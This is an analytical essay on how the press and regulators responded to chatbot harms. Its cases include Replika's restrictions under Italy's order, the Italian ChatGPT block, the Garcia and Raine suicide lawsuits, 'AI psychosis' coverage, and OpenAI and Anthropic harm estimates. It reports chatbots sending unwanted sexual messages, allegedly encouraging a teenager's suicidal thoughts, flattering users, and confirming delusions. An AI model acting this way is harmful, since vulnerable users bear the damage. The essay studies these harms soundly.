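Replika is a companion chatbot from the American company Luka. Users design a character and choose whether it acts as a friend, a romantic partner or a mentor. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) reported that it had 2 million users, 250,000 of whom paid for extra features. Many of them used it for erotic role-play, in which user and chatbot exchange sexual messages in character.

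Complaints came before any restriction. According to a press article in the AI Incident Database, the news site Motherboard reported in January 2023 that many users were receiving increasingly vulgar messages, even when they had not started an erotic scene.

On 2 February, Italy's data-protection authority issued an urgent order on Replika. The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), opens with recent press reports of tests on the app, which had pointed to risks for children and emotionally fragile people. In its own checks, the authority found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and did not block a user who admitted to being a child.

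The authority acted on different legal grounds, under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's law on personal information. It found that Luka had not explained how it used children's data. Luka also could not claim that it needed the data to fulfil a contract, because children cannot make such a contract under Italian law. The authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy, and Luka closed the service there.

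So the Replika order used data-protection law to respond to reported danger. It fits the spiral up to this point, although the authority cited tests and complaints in app-store reviews rather than a case of a child coming to harm.

At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had previously joined in now replied with lines such as "let's change the subject". The reason is disputed:

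- Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that the change had nothing to do with the Italian order or with pressure from investors. Kuyda said she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards.
- De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, describe it as a response to the order.
- Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, a consumer guide, attributes it to complaints that the chatbots were too forward and even abusive.

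Garante Privacy's later decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), summarises a letter of March 2023 in which Luka listed its limits on sexual chat among the steps it had taken with regard to the order. The letter is in some tension with Kuyda's denial. But neither statement settles the matter, because a company has good reason to present any helpful change to a regulator as compliance and to tell journalists that it acted on principle.

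Many users were distraught. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who considered himself married to his Replika, told Tong that the chatbot was "a shell of her former self". Another user compared the change to a lobotomy. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

De Freitas and colleagues studied this reaction. They surveyed 101 users from Replika forums, who on average felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. They also found more signs of mourning and poor mental health in forum posts from after the change than in posts from before it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises two further results. Replika users reacted with more sadness and more talk of loss than ChatGPT users did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. When Replika users imagined losing various things, they expected to mourn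 only a pet more than their companion, which ranked above a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car.

These studies are good evidence that the change hurt some people, but not that it hurt most of Replika's 2 million users. People who join a forum about their chatbot are probably more attached to it than other users, and those who are upset have more reason to post. De Freitas and colleagues don't treat their samples as representative of the general population. Sad language in a post also isn't enough to diagnose the person who wrote it.

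The distress was a harm caused by the restriction, but it was not behavioural amplification. The original complaint was that the chatbot sent sexual messages to children and to adults who didn't want them, so amplification would mean more such messages, on Replika or on the services its users moved to. The research on distress did not measure whether such messages increased.

There is also no count of where Replika's users went. Butterworth met a woman on a forum who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began to role-play with each other by text. He had partly replaced a chatbot with a person, so his case was neither clearly a switch to another chatbot nor clearly giving chatbots up. Character.AI was growing very fast, with 65 million visits in January 2023, but that was before Replika's change, so the change can't have caused it. Tong also reported that Character.AI had recently removed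 pornographic content, though a spokesperson said the company had never supported any. Better evidence on switching comes from 2025 and 2026, after restrictions such as Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors.

On 24 March, Luka gave its angriest customers a reason to stay by letting people who had joined before 1 February restore their old companions, including the erotic role-play. Newer users did not get this option, so those who wanted erotic role-play had to find it elsewhere or do without.

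In June 2023, the Italian authority agreed to suspend its order if Luka met several conditions. These included an age check at registration and a waiting period, which Luka set at 24 hours, so that children the app had turned away couldn't immediately try again with a different date of birth. In May 2025, Garante Privacy's press notice *AI* announced a €5 million fine, which Luka was contesting in court.

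### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The same authority issued an urgent order against OpenAI on 30 March 2023, objecting that the company had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) restates other grounds, including that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13. The Italian news agency AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), published the day after the order, also mentions a leak on 20 March of users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

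The order is a poor example of the spiral because most of the authority's objections concerned how OpenAI handled data, and would have applied even if every answer had been harmless. The leak was also a failure of OpenAI's security, not a problem with the chatbot's answers. The missing age check does resemble the Replika case, since the authority worried that children might receive unsuitable answers.

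OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, according to IRIS Legal Observations, a European legal bulletin. In April, the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI made certain changes. Garante Privacy's press notice *ChatGPT* set a deadline of the end of the month. ChatGPT returned to Italy in late April.

The block is still useful evidence, because one country lost access to a popular chatbot almost overnight while its neighbours kept it. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* to study how people got round the restriction. They looked at the use of virtual private networks (VPNs) and Tor. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another computer, often abroad, so that an Italian can appear to be in France. Tor hides where traffic comes from by passing it through a chain of volunteers' computers.

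Kreitmeir and Raschky collected daily figures on Google searches about VPNs and on Tor users for 25 EU countries from 13 March to 7 April 2023, leaving out weekends. They then used the other countries' figures to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block, a method known as synthetic control. The difference between that estimate and the actual Italian figures is the measured effect:

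| Measure | Effect in Italy |
|---|---|
| Searches about VPNs, first working day | up 52.2 points |
| Searches about VPNs, average over the working week | up 20.6 points |
| Tor users with ordinary connections, weekly average | no clear change |
| Tor users with "bridge" connections, weekly average | up about 9.4% |

The points in the table measure relative search interest, so the first figure doesn't mean that half of all Italian searches were about VPNs. The jump faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Many people may also have looked up VPNs and never used one, but Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't check this because they had no daily data on VPN use.

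The Tor result is harder to interpret. A bridge is an unlisted entrance to the Tor network, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people chose bridges to make ChatGPT less likely to block them. But traffic reaches a website from the point where it leaves the network, not where it enters, so a bridge would not help much to avoid a block. The increase may still have come from people trying whatever they could.

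The revised version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), keeps these findings but calls them tentative. It drops the first version's result that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half for two working days. With a larger sample of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, the researchers found no significant overall change in output, although less experienced programmers briefly became more productive. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the block, estimated an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity, so the effect on work remains unsettled. It also found that searches for "VPN" rose in Italy during the block and returned to normal afterwards.

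Both studies suggest that some Italians tried to get round the block. Anyone who succeeded was using ChatGPT again, with largely the same safeguards, rather than a less monitored tool. A VPN mainly lets users escape protections that depend on location, such as a rule that applies only in Italy. Other people may have switched to a different chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky name Claude and Google's Bard as alternatives but did not measure whether anyone used them. People also had less reason to find a permanent replacement than they would have had under a lasting ban, because the block lasted about a month and came with a public promise that the service could return.

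### Did the news make the Dutch public more worried?

These episodes don't show what ordinary readers came to believe. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test, because it followed both the news about ChatGPT and its readers' opinions. It surveyed the same panel of Dutch adults four times between January and October 2023, a period that included the Sydney story and both Italian orders. The sample for analysis shrank from 1,212 to 750 as participants dropped out.

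The researchers also collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from eleven Dutch news outlets over the same ten months. A computer model classified each sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. It agreed fairly well with a human reader on a test set of 100 sentences.

They then estimated how much negative news each person had probably seen in the four weeks before each survey. For each outlet, the calculation was roughly:

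exposure = days a week the person reads it × articles about ChatGPT × share that is negative

Suppose someone reads a newspaper five days a week, and it has printed ten articles in which a fifth of the sentences about ChatGPT are negative. That newspaper adds 5 × 10 × 0.2 = 10 to the person's score. The full score is the sum across all outlets, and the researchers could compare it with changes in the person's opinion.

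Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the questions about its effect on society. Their average answers changed little:

| Survey in 2023 | Had heard of ChatGPT | Size of effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | Direction of effect (1 = worse, 7 = better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 56% | 4.83 | 3.58 |
| March–April | 73% | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| July–August | 84% | 5.09 | 3.54 |
| September–October | 88% | 5.11 | 3.59 |

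News coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 54% of those with high exposure to articles about it would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with low exposure.

News coverage increased early in the year and then declined. The overall tone of the articles stayed about the same, while the share of negative sentences fell. After the spring, people's views became slightly more positive. Dubèl and colleagues found no significant link between the tone of the news people had probably seen and changes in their opinions, and concluded that neither the press nor the public showed signs of a moral panic.

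The averages moved only once in the direction you would expect from a panic. Between the winter and spring surveys, when the Sydney story, the Replika order and the block on ChatGPT were in the news, people came to expect a larger and somewhat worse effect on society. But the drop was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and it had disappeared by autumn. The group had also changed, because it now included people who had only just heard of ChatGPT. The researchers' statistical model can't explain the drop, because it compares each answer with the same person's previous one and so measures the trend only from spring onwards.

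In the model, a typical increase in exposure to negative news (one standard deviation) went with a change in opinion of −0.01 standard deviations, give or take about 0.08. That leaves little room for a large effect of exposure as the study measured it. However, the measure was crude. It was accurate only if people kept reading their usual newspapers as often as they had reported in the first survey, and it did not record which articles they opened. Such errors tend to hide real effects, although the same approach did detect the effect on awareness.

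A more serious limit is that the survey asked whether ChatGPT would make society better or worse, not how often chatbots harm people. Someone could think that ChatGPT would do more good than harm and still greatly overestimate how many users it endangers. The study therefore counts against the idea that news coverage in 2023 turned the Dutch against ChatGPT, but it does not test whether coverage made rare failures seem common.

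Dubèl and colleagues offer several reasons why no panic appeared. Journalists may have learned to report new technology more calmly, and governments may have begun to regulate it earlier. ChatGPT also seemed likely to affect the jobs of highly skilled workers, whereas panics usually concern vulnerable groups. Or the panic might not have happened yet. Earlier alarms about technology mostly concerned children, who may not yet have been using chatbots much in 2023.

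## 2024 to early 2026: How the press reported deaths and delusions linked to chatbots

Two lawsuits, each over a teenager's suicide, shaped how the press later wrote about chatbots. The first came a year after the Dutch survey ended in October 2023. In 2025, journalists also reported on adults who had become delusional during long conversations with a chatbot, and many called this "AI psychosis".

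### The Garcia and Raine cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that he died by suicide because of long, deeply intimate exchanges with the platform's characters. The case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, after the company's legal name. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders, who had rejoined Google weeks earlier in a $2.7 billion deal.

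Character.AI argued that what its chatbots wrote was free speech protected by the US First Amendment. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first such suit against OpenAI on 26 August 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT cut him off from his family and encouraged his suicidal thoughts, that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages, and that nobody acted. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. Both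 accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and do harm in another.

*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a much larger group of cases. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The local news site Focal News put the number at 33 by 1 December in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

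Even the name for these suits can mislead. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) described all twelve as wrongful-death suits, but the summary in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) includes living plaintiffs who allege that ChatGPT harmed their own mental health.

### "AI psychosis"

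A person with psychosis loses touch with reality, for instance through hallucinations or delusions (fixed false beliefs). Journalists and commentators use the phrase "AI psychosis" for delusions that develop or worsen while someone is using a chatbot heavily. It is not a diagnosis in either of the main manuals psychiatrists use.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) attributes much of the public concern to a few prominent cases and to the lawsuits against Character.AI. One of the cases is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after a chatbot encouraged him. The label "AI psychosis" became common only years later and was applied to his case retroactively, much as newspapers in 1964 attached "Mod" to a stabbing that took place before the seaside disturbances.

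According to the paper, the phrase lumps together conditions that psychiatrists normally keep apart, and it can make fairly ordinary beliefs and behaviour look like illness. "AI-induced psychosis" sounds more precise, but it means that the chatbot caused the illness, which is the point in dispute. Some psychiatrists use these terms anyway. Adrian Preda, writing in *Psychiatric News* in 2025, called AI-induced psychosis a new "complex clinical syndrome". In August 2026, the subtitle of *An Echo Chamber of One* still treated whether AI psychosis should be a distinct clinical entity as an open question.

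The name "AI psychosis" may help families to recognise a crisis and get help sooner. It may also produce the sensitisation that Cohen saw after the seaside disturbances. Psychosis often begins in the late teens or twenties, and many people of that age use chatbots, so some first episodes will coincide with heavy use by chance. Before 2025, a family might have blamed such an episode on stress or drugs, but families who have read about AI psychosis may now look at the chat history first.

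### What 71 news articles contained

The most detailed study of this coverage is a review by Chung and colleagues. They searched Google News for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI companion" combined with terms such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "delusion", and screened the first 100 results of each search. They included articles from recognised news outlets, in English or French, that described a specific case in which someone's mental health had deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. Of 214 articles, 71 met these criteria, and these described 36 cases. US outlets published 48 of the 71 articles and Canadian outlets published 13.

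Two people coded each article and settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded only what the article contained and did not check it against medical or court records. The totals in the main results below differ because the researchers left some entries blank.

| Feature of the article | Number |
|---|---|
| Alarmist headline | 29 of 71 |
| "Moral panic" headline | 8 of 71 |
| Neutral or informational headline | 24 of 71 |
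| Notes another possible explanation | 4 of 71 |
| Gives crisis resources, such as a helpline | 18 of 71 |
| Rests mainly on chat logs or screenshots | 34 of 61 |
| Rests on police or medical records | 1 of 61 |
| Uses "alleged" as its main causal word | 33 of 61 |
| Uses "caused" as its main causal word | 5 of 61 |
| Contains a call for regulation | 51 of 60 |

The search terms shaped some of the results. Extra searches included "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide", so it isn't surprising that suicide was the most common outcome, or that 51 articles concerned ChatGPT and 10 Character.AI. Searches that named other chatbots might have found more cases involving them.

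The search covered articles published since November 2022, but all 71 in the sample appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, so it misses the first reports of both the Garcia and the Raine suits. Chung and colleagues take the dates as a sign of intensified media attention. Attention probably was high, since Garcia and the Raines testified to Congress in the week of the earliest article. But Google News favours recent articles from popular outlets, so a search in early 2026 would mostly return recent articles even if coverage had been just as heavy a year earlier. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) give this bias as a reason for not using Google News in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*.

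Chung and colleagues classed just over half of the headlines as either alarmist or "moral panic". They called a headline alarmist if it emphasised danger, catastrophe or imminent threat. Their methods section doesn't define a "moral panic" headline, so it is unclear how the two groups differed. Both labels describe tone rather than accuracy, and a headline that warns of danger after a child's death can be accurate. The researchers had no equivalent of Cohen's arrest and damage figures to check the articles against.

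One headline from outside their sample does go further than the facts. On 26 August 2025, *Psychiatric Times* ran an opinion column titled *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm*. OpenAI had acknowledged failing to notice signs of illness, which is a different fault from causing it. A few weeks before the column, it wrote that there had been rare instances in which one of its models, GPT-4o, "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

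The articles' omissions are the stronger evidence of distortion. Only four of the 71 mentioned any other explanation for what had happened. Twelve reported that the person had a history of mental illness, but in 38 the researchers could not tell whether there was one. Readers need this information to judge how much the chatbot mattered, and Adam Raine's history is central to OpenAI's defence. Some omissions are understandable, because relatives may not know the person's history or may not want to discuss it with a reporter.

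Most articles relied on chat logs or screenshots, which are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, often better than memory, but much weaker evidence of why a person died. In the KQED article, the father of a 15-year-old boy who died in Lebanon said that "eudaimonia", a Greek philosophical term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. The count can show that the boy and ChatGPT discussed the idea at length, but not how the discussion affected him.

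### Careful words and a single explanation

Chung and colleagues expected many articles to use causal language stronger than their evidence, but the articles' wording gives this only limited support. "Alleged" was by far the most common causal term, followed by "contributed to" in 14 articles, and only five articles used "caused". Among the 34 articles that relied on chat logs, 23 used "alleged" and one used "caused". Journalists quoted experts in 48 of the 71 articles.

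But 45 of 61 articles attributed the harm mainly to the AI system's behaviour, and another eight to the company or its design choices. A typical article therefore hedged its claim about the chatbot but offered no other explanation. That could still leave readers with a strong impression that the chatbot was to blame. The study did not survey readers, so it can't show whether this happened.

Lawsuits help explain both the caution and the choice of cases. At least 42 of the articles mentioned one, and journalists have legal reasons to write "alleged" when a case is undecided. Reporters can also get a complete story from a complaint, with named people, a company to blame and extracts from the chats. Chung and colleagues suggest that this makes extreme outcomes more visible, since a death is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a slow loss of sleep or friends. Each lawsuit then leads to more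 news, such as a hearing or a settlement.

Few articles reported that a company disputed the claims about its chatbot. Of 60 articles with an entry for the company's response, 27 mentioned new safety measures, 17 reported that the company had no comment, and four reported a denial or dispute.

### Why one death can count many times

The review's abstract presents the 57% figure for suicide as a share of cases, but it is a share of articles. News organisations don't cover all cases equally, so the two shares may differ.

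If 7 of the 36 cases were deaths with six articles each, and the other 29 people survived and got one article each, the total would still be 71 articles. Deaths would then account for 59% of the articles but only 19% of the cases. This breakdown is invented, and the true share of deaths could be higher or lower. Chung and colleagues published their dataset with an identifier for each case, so a recount by case should be possible.

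The same problem affects the comparison between age groups, which also counts articles rather than people. The abstract reports fatal outcomes for 19 of 21 minors and 17 of 35 adults, which makes a crisis involving a chatbot look far more likely to kill a teenager than an adult. But all ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, and several may have been about the same boy. Editors may also choose to run stories about teenagers who died and adults who survived.

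Accounts gathered outside the news are quite different from those in the press. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports that people submitted to an online survey between August 2025 and February 2026 about themselves or someone close to them. Raters found signs of delusional beliefs in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four reports, or about 2%, described a death by suicide.

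Neither source gives the true mix of harms. The survey could not include people who had died, and its respondents chose to take part. Some may also have learned from the news what to call their experience. Still, the gap between 2% and 57% suggests that someone who learned about chatbot-related crises only from the press would greatly overestimate how often they end in death.

### How much AI news is about harm?

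Chung and colleagues searched for articles about harm and discarded everything else, so their sample can show how journalists write about a death, but not what share of all AI news is about deaths. To measure that share, researchers would have to start with all AI news and count the articles about deaths.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos ran two large studies of how news articles describe the negative effects of AI. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, they collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 AI-related terms. They could read 42,853 of these, from 27 countries, and used GPT-4o to pick out the articles that described negative effects and sort those effects into categories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used a similar method on 31,252 articles from six countries.

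| | 27 countries | 6 countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles read | 42,853 | 31,252 |
| Articles with a negative effect | 16,312 (38%) | 12,385 (40%) |
| Closest category to chatbot-related crises | "Cognitive risks" | "Human-computer interaction" |
| Share of the negative articles | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Share of all AI articles | about 5% | about 4% |

Most AI articles described no negative effect, and most of those that did were not about mental health. In the larger study, half of the negative articles concerned risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third concerned legal matters, such as privacy and discrimination. The "cognitive risks" category included mental health, but also over-reliance on AI and the loss of human creativity. In the six-country study, over-reliance and unsafe use formed one category, which received the least coverage of the seven. News about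 mental health and chatbots must therefore have been a small part of AI news in this period.

The percentages are approximate. In the larger study, GPT-4o's categories often differed from those of human coders, and it plainly miscategorized 14.6% of a test sample. The researchers placed Chail's chatbot under violent content, so some relevant articles were in other categories. Paywalls and missing pages also kept them from reading most of the articles they found. The two studies aren't independent evidence, because they drew on the same news database for the same months.

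The bigger problem is that both samples end in October 2024, the month Garcia sued, so they predate the coverage of teenage deaths. The share of articles about mental health may have grown a great deal since then, but confirming that would require repeating the count for 2025 and 2026.

### Can reports of suicide lead to more suicides?

The coverage might itself lead to more deaths, because some vulnerable people who read about a suicide may imitate it. In 1974, the American sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers reported a suicide on the front page, and rose more when the suicide got more publicity.

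In 2020, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the results of earlier studies and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. They found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide.

Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine were not celebrities, so the 13% figure does not apply to them directly. But teenagers may identify with someone their own age. Madelyn Gould and colleagues studied American communities where several teenagers had taken their own lives within a short time. After the first death, local newspapers published an average of about seven stories on suicide, compared with about five in similar communities where no further deaths followed. The extra coverage may have contributed to the later deaths, but newspapers may also have given more space to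 communities that were already in trouble.

None of this research was about chatbots. If coverage of the Garcia and Raine cases did lead to imitation, most of the people who died might never have discussed suicide with a chatbot. Coverage would then have increased suicides but not chatbot failures, and an amplification spiral about chatbots requires more chatbot failures. A death would count as both a suicide and a chatbot failure if the reader had taken the story to a chatbot and got a dangerous answer.

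Health organisations have long published advice for journalists on this risk. The World Health Organization, which revised its guidance in 2023, asks them not to use sensational headlines, describe the method, quote suicide notes or attribute a death to a single cause, and to tell readers where to find help. There is some evidence that such advice works. After Austrian newspapers adopted similar guidelines in 1987, suicides of the kind they had been reporting fell sharply. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found in 2010 that stories about people who had got through a suicidal crisis were associated with a fall in suicides.

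By these standards, much of the chatbot coverage was poor. Only 18 of the 71 articles gave crisis resources, and only four mentioned another explanation. Crisis resources are easy to include. KQED's article, for example, opens by telling American readers who are thinking about suicide to call or text 988. Chat logs are harder to handle, because a person's last messages to a chatbot may resemble a suicide note and may mention a method.

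### A panic or a public service?

People who regard this coverage as a moral panic can point to the alarmist headlines, the missing explanations and the frequent calls for regulation. They can also argue that little about the problem is new. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary by the psychologists Per Carlbring and Gerhard Andersson, draws lessons from delusions about older media. Chung and colleagues cite K. R. Head, who argued instead that a chatbot differs from a film or a web page because it answers, adapts to the user and responds to emotion. That seems at least partly right, since, unlike television, a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion.

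The main defence of the coverage is that reporters and lawyers exposed faults the companies had not disclosed. In the best example, OpenAI acknowledged the day after the Raines sued that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. This matters for safety because the people most attached to a chatbot tend to have the longest conversations with it. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", so it evidently knew before the lawsuit, although it didn't say for how long.

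In a post on the day of the suit, OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so now. By that account, publicity led the company to release information it already planned to share, but sooner.

OpenAI had also disclosed some faults before the suit. In spring 2025, it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering and published an explanation. Its statement about missed signs of delusion came in early August. But outside pressure may have contributed to these disclosures, since users had complained loudly about the flattery, and the *New York Times* had published an investigation into ChatGPT and delusions in June. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and said the work was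 already under way. It's difficult to tell how much of this the company would have done without the press coverage.

Some information came from a leak rather than from OpenAI's announcements or its chatbot. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that treated "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. The paper is evidence about the company's commercial aims, but it does not show that anyone designed ChatGPT to isolate users, as the Raines allege it isolated their son.

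Journalists and their critics are partly answering different questions. One well-documented conversation can expose a design fault, just as one crash can expose a fault in an aircraft. But without knowing how many users or conversations the reported cases came from, neither side can show whether the harm is widespread or the alarm disproportionate. The coverage could therefore have served the public by revealing a fault and still have misled readers about how common the harm was.

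The most serious claims about hidden faults remain unproven. The Raines allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide, and that it cut short safety testing to release GPT-4o early. If their case goes to trial, internal records and sworn testimony could confirm or refute these claims. Garcia settled, so her claims against Character.AI will not be tested at trial.

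## 2025 and 2026: Counting the harms behind the headlines

News coverage lacked a total to compare the reported cases with. In 2025 and 2026, two AI companies, a blogger and some clinicians supplied part of this information, though they counted different things. OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of distress, and Anthropic estimated how many conversations could mislead the user. The blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers how many people they knew who had lost touch with reality while using a chatbot.

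OpenAI could not have produced its figures much earlier. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company's investigators at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI published three estimates, including one of suicidal planning that comes to 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

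| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* repeats *Wired* magazine's estimate that about 2.4 million people might be expressing suicidal thoughts or putting ChatGPT before their relationships, school or work. That figure is the sum of the second and third rows. If the same people made up both rows, the true total would be 1.2 million.

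OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. It also did not publish how often the chatbot answered these people badly. It published only an estimate that an update to its GPT-5 model had cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, which is consistent with very different numbers of people. If 10% of the 1.2 million had been getting a bad reply each week, the update would have reduced their number from 120,000 to 42,000. If only 1% had been getting one, the number would have fallen from 12,000 to 4,200.

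Experts also disagree about which replies are bad. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

One news report appears to have presented a test result as a real-world failure rate, probably because no real-world rate was available. According to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, OpenAI admitted that its tools fail to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The number apparently comes from a test in which OpenAI's new model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those standards covered more than referring people to help. OpenAI had also chosen the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it wrote that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. The failure rate in everyday conversations could therefore be much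 lower.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new share for any warning sign. Applying the old 0.15% would give 1.35 million people, but the chatbot and its users had both changed since October, so that share may no longer hold.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that under 2% used it for more than three hours without a break (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). These figures measure use rather than harm, and the average is a poor guide to the heaviest users, who worry clinicians most. If 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT (an invented figure), 2% would be 200,000. OpenAI also reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes.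 Without a similar group who saw no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have stopped anyway.

On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published a much harsher assessment. Its staff had tried more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, some of them after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts triggered no alert to the linked parent's account. OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active and that most of the tests had probably finished by then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters story. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Because the testers wrote dangerous messages on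 purpose, their results are evidence about the safeguards and can't show how often real teenagers need them.

### Distress that people bring to a chatbot

Many people are in distress whether or not they use a chatbot. Mental Health America, a campaign group cited by eMarketer, estimates that 23.4% of American adults had a mental illness in the past year. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, 5% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the previous year, and 1.4% had made a plan.

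These yearly shares are much higher than OpenAI's 0.15%, but the comparison is misleading because OpenAI counted a single week. Suppose that everyone who makes a plan in a given year remains in that state for five weeks. In an average week, the share of adults with a plan would then be:

1.4% × 5/52 = about 0.13%

That is close to OpenAI's figure. The five weeks are a guess, and a different guess would change the answer. ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many of those who have a plan will never mention it to a chatbot. The calculation shows only that 0.15% is plausible even if ChatGPT makes nobody suicidal.

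We also can't conclude that ChatGPT is harmless, because it could worsen the condition of some people in that 0.15% and help others without changing the total. People may turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis and nobody else is awake, which would raise the share of distressed users even if the chatbot did no harm. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare people who use chatbots with similar people who don't, or follow the same people over time.

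### Anthropic's count of misleading conversations

Anthropic's researchers came closer to counting failures because they looked at the chatbot's messages as well as the user's. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for those that could lead a person to false beliefs, moral judgements that were not really their own, or actions they might regret.

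One AI model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs about reality, a conversation counted as mild if Claude left a small factual error uncorrected and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information.

Severe cases of this kind made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The researchers called this "potential" distortion, since a user may read a bad answer and ignore it. They also looked for signs that the user had adopted the false belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. In another 0.018%, users had done something they seemed to regret, often sending a message Claude had drafted. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to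 the chat to mention it.

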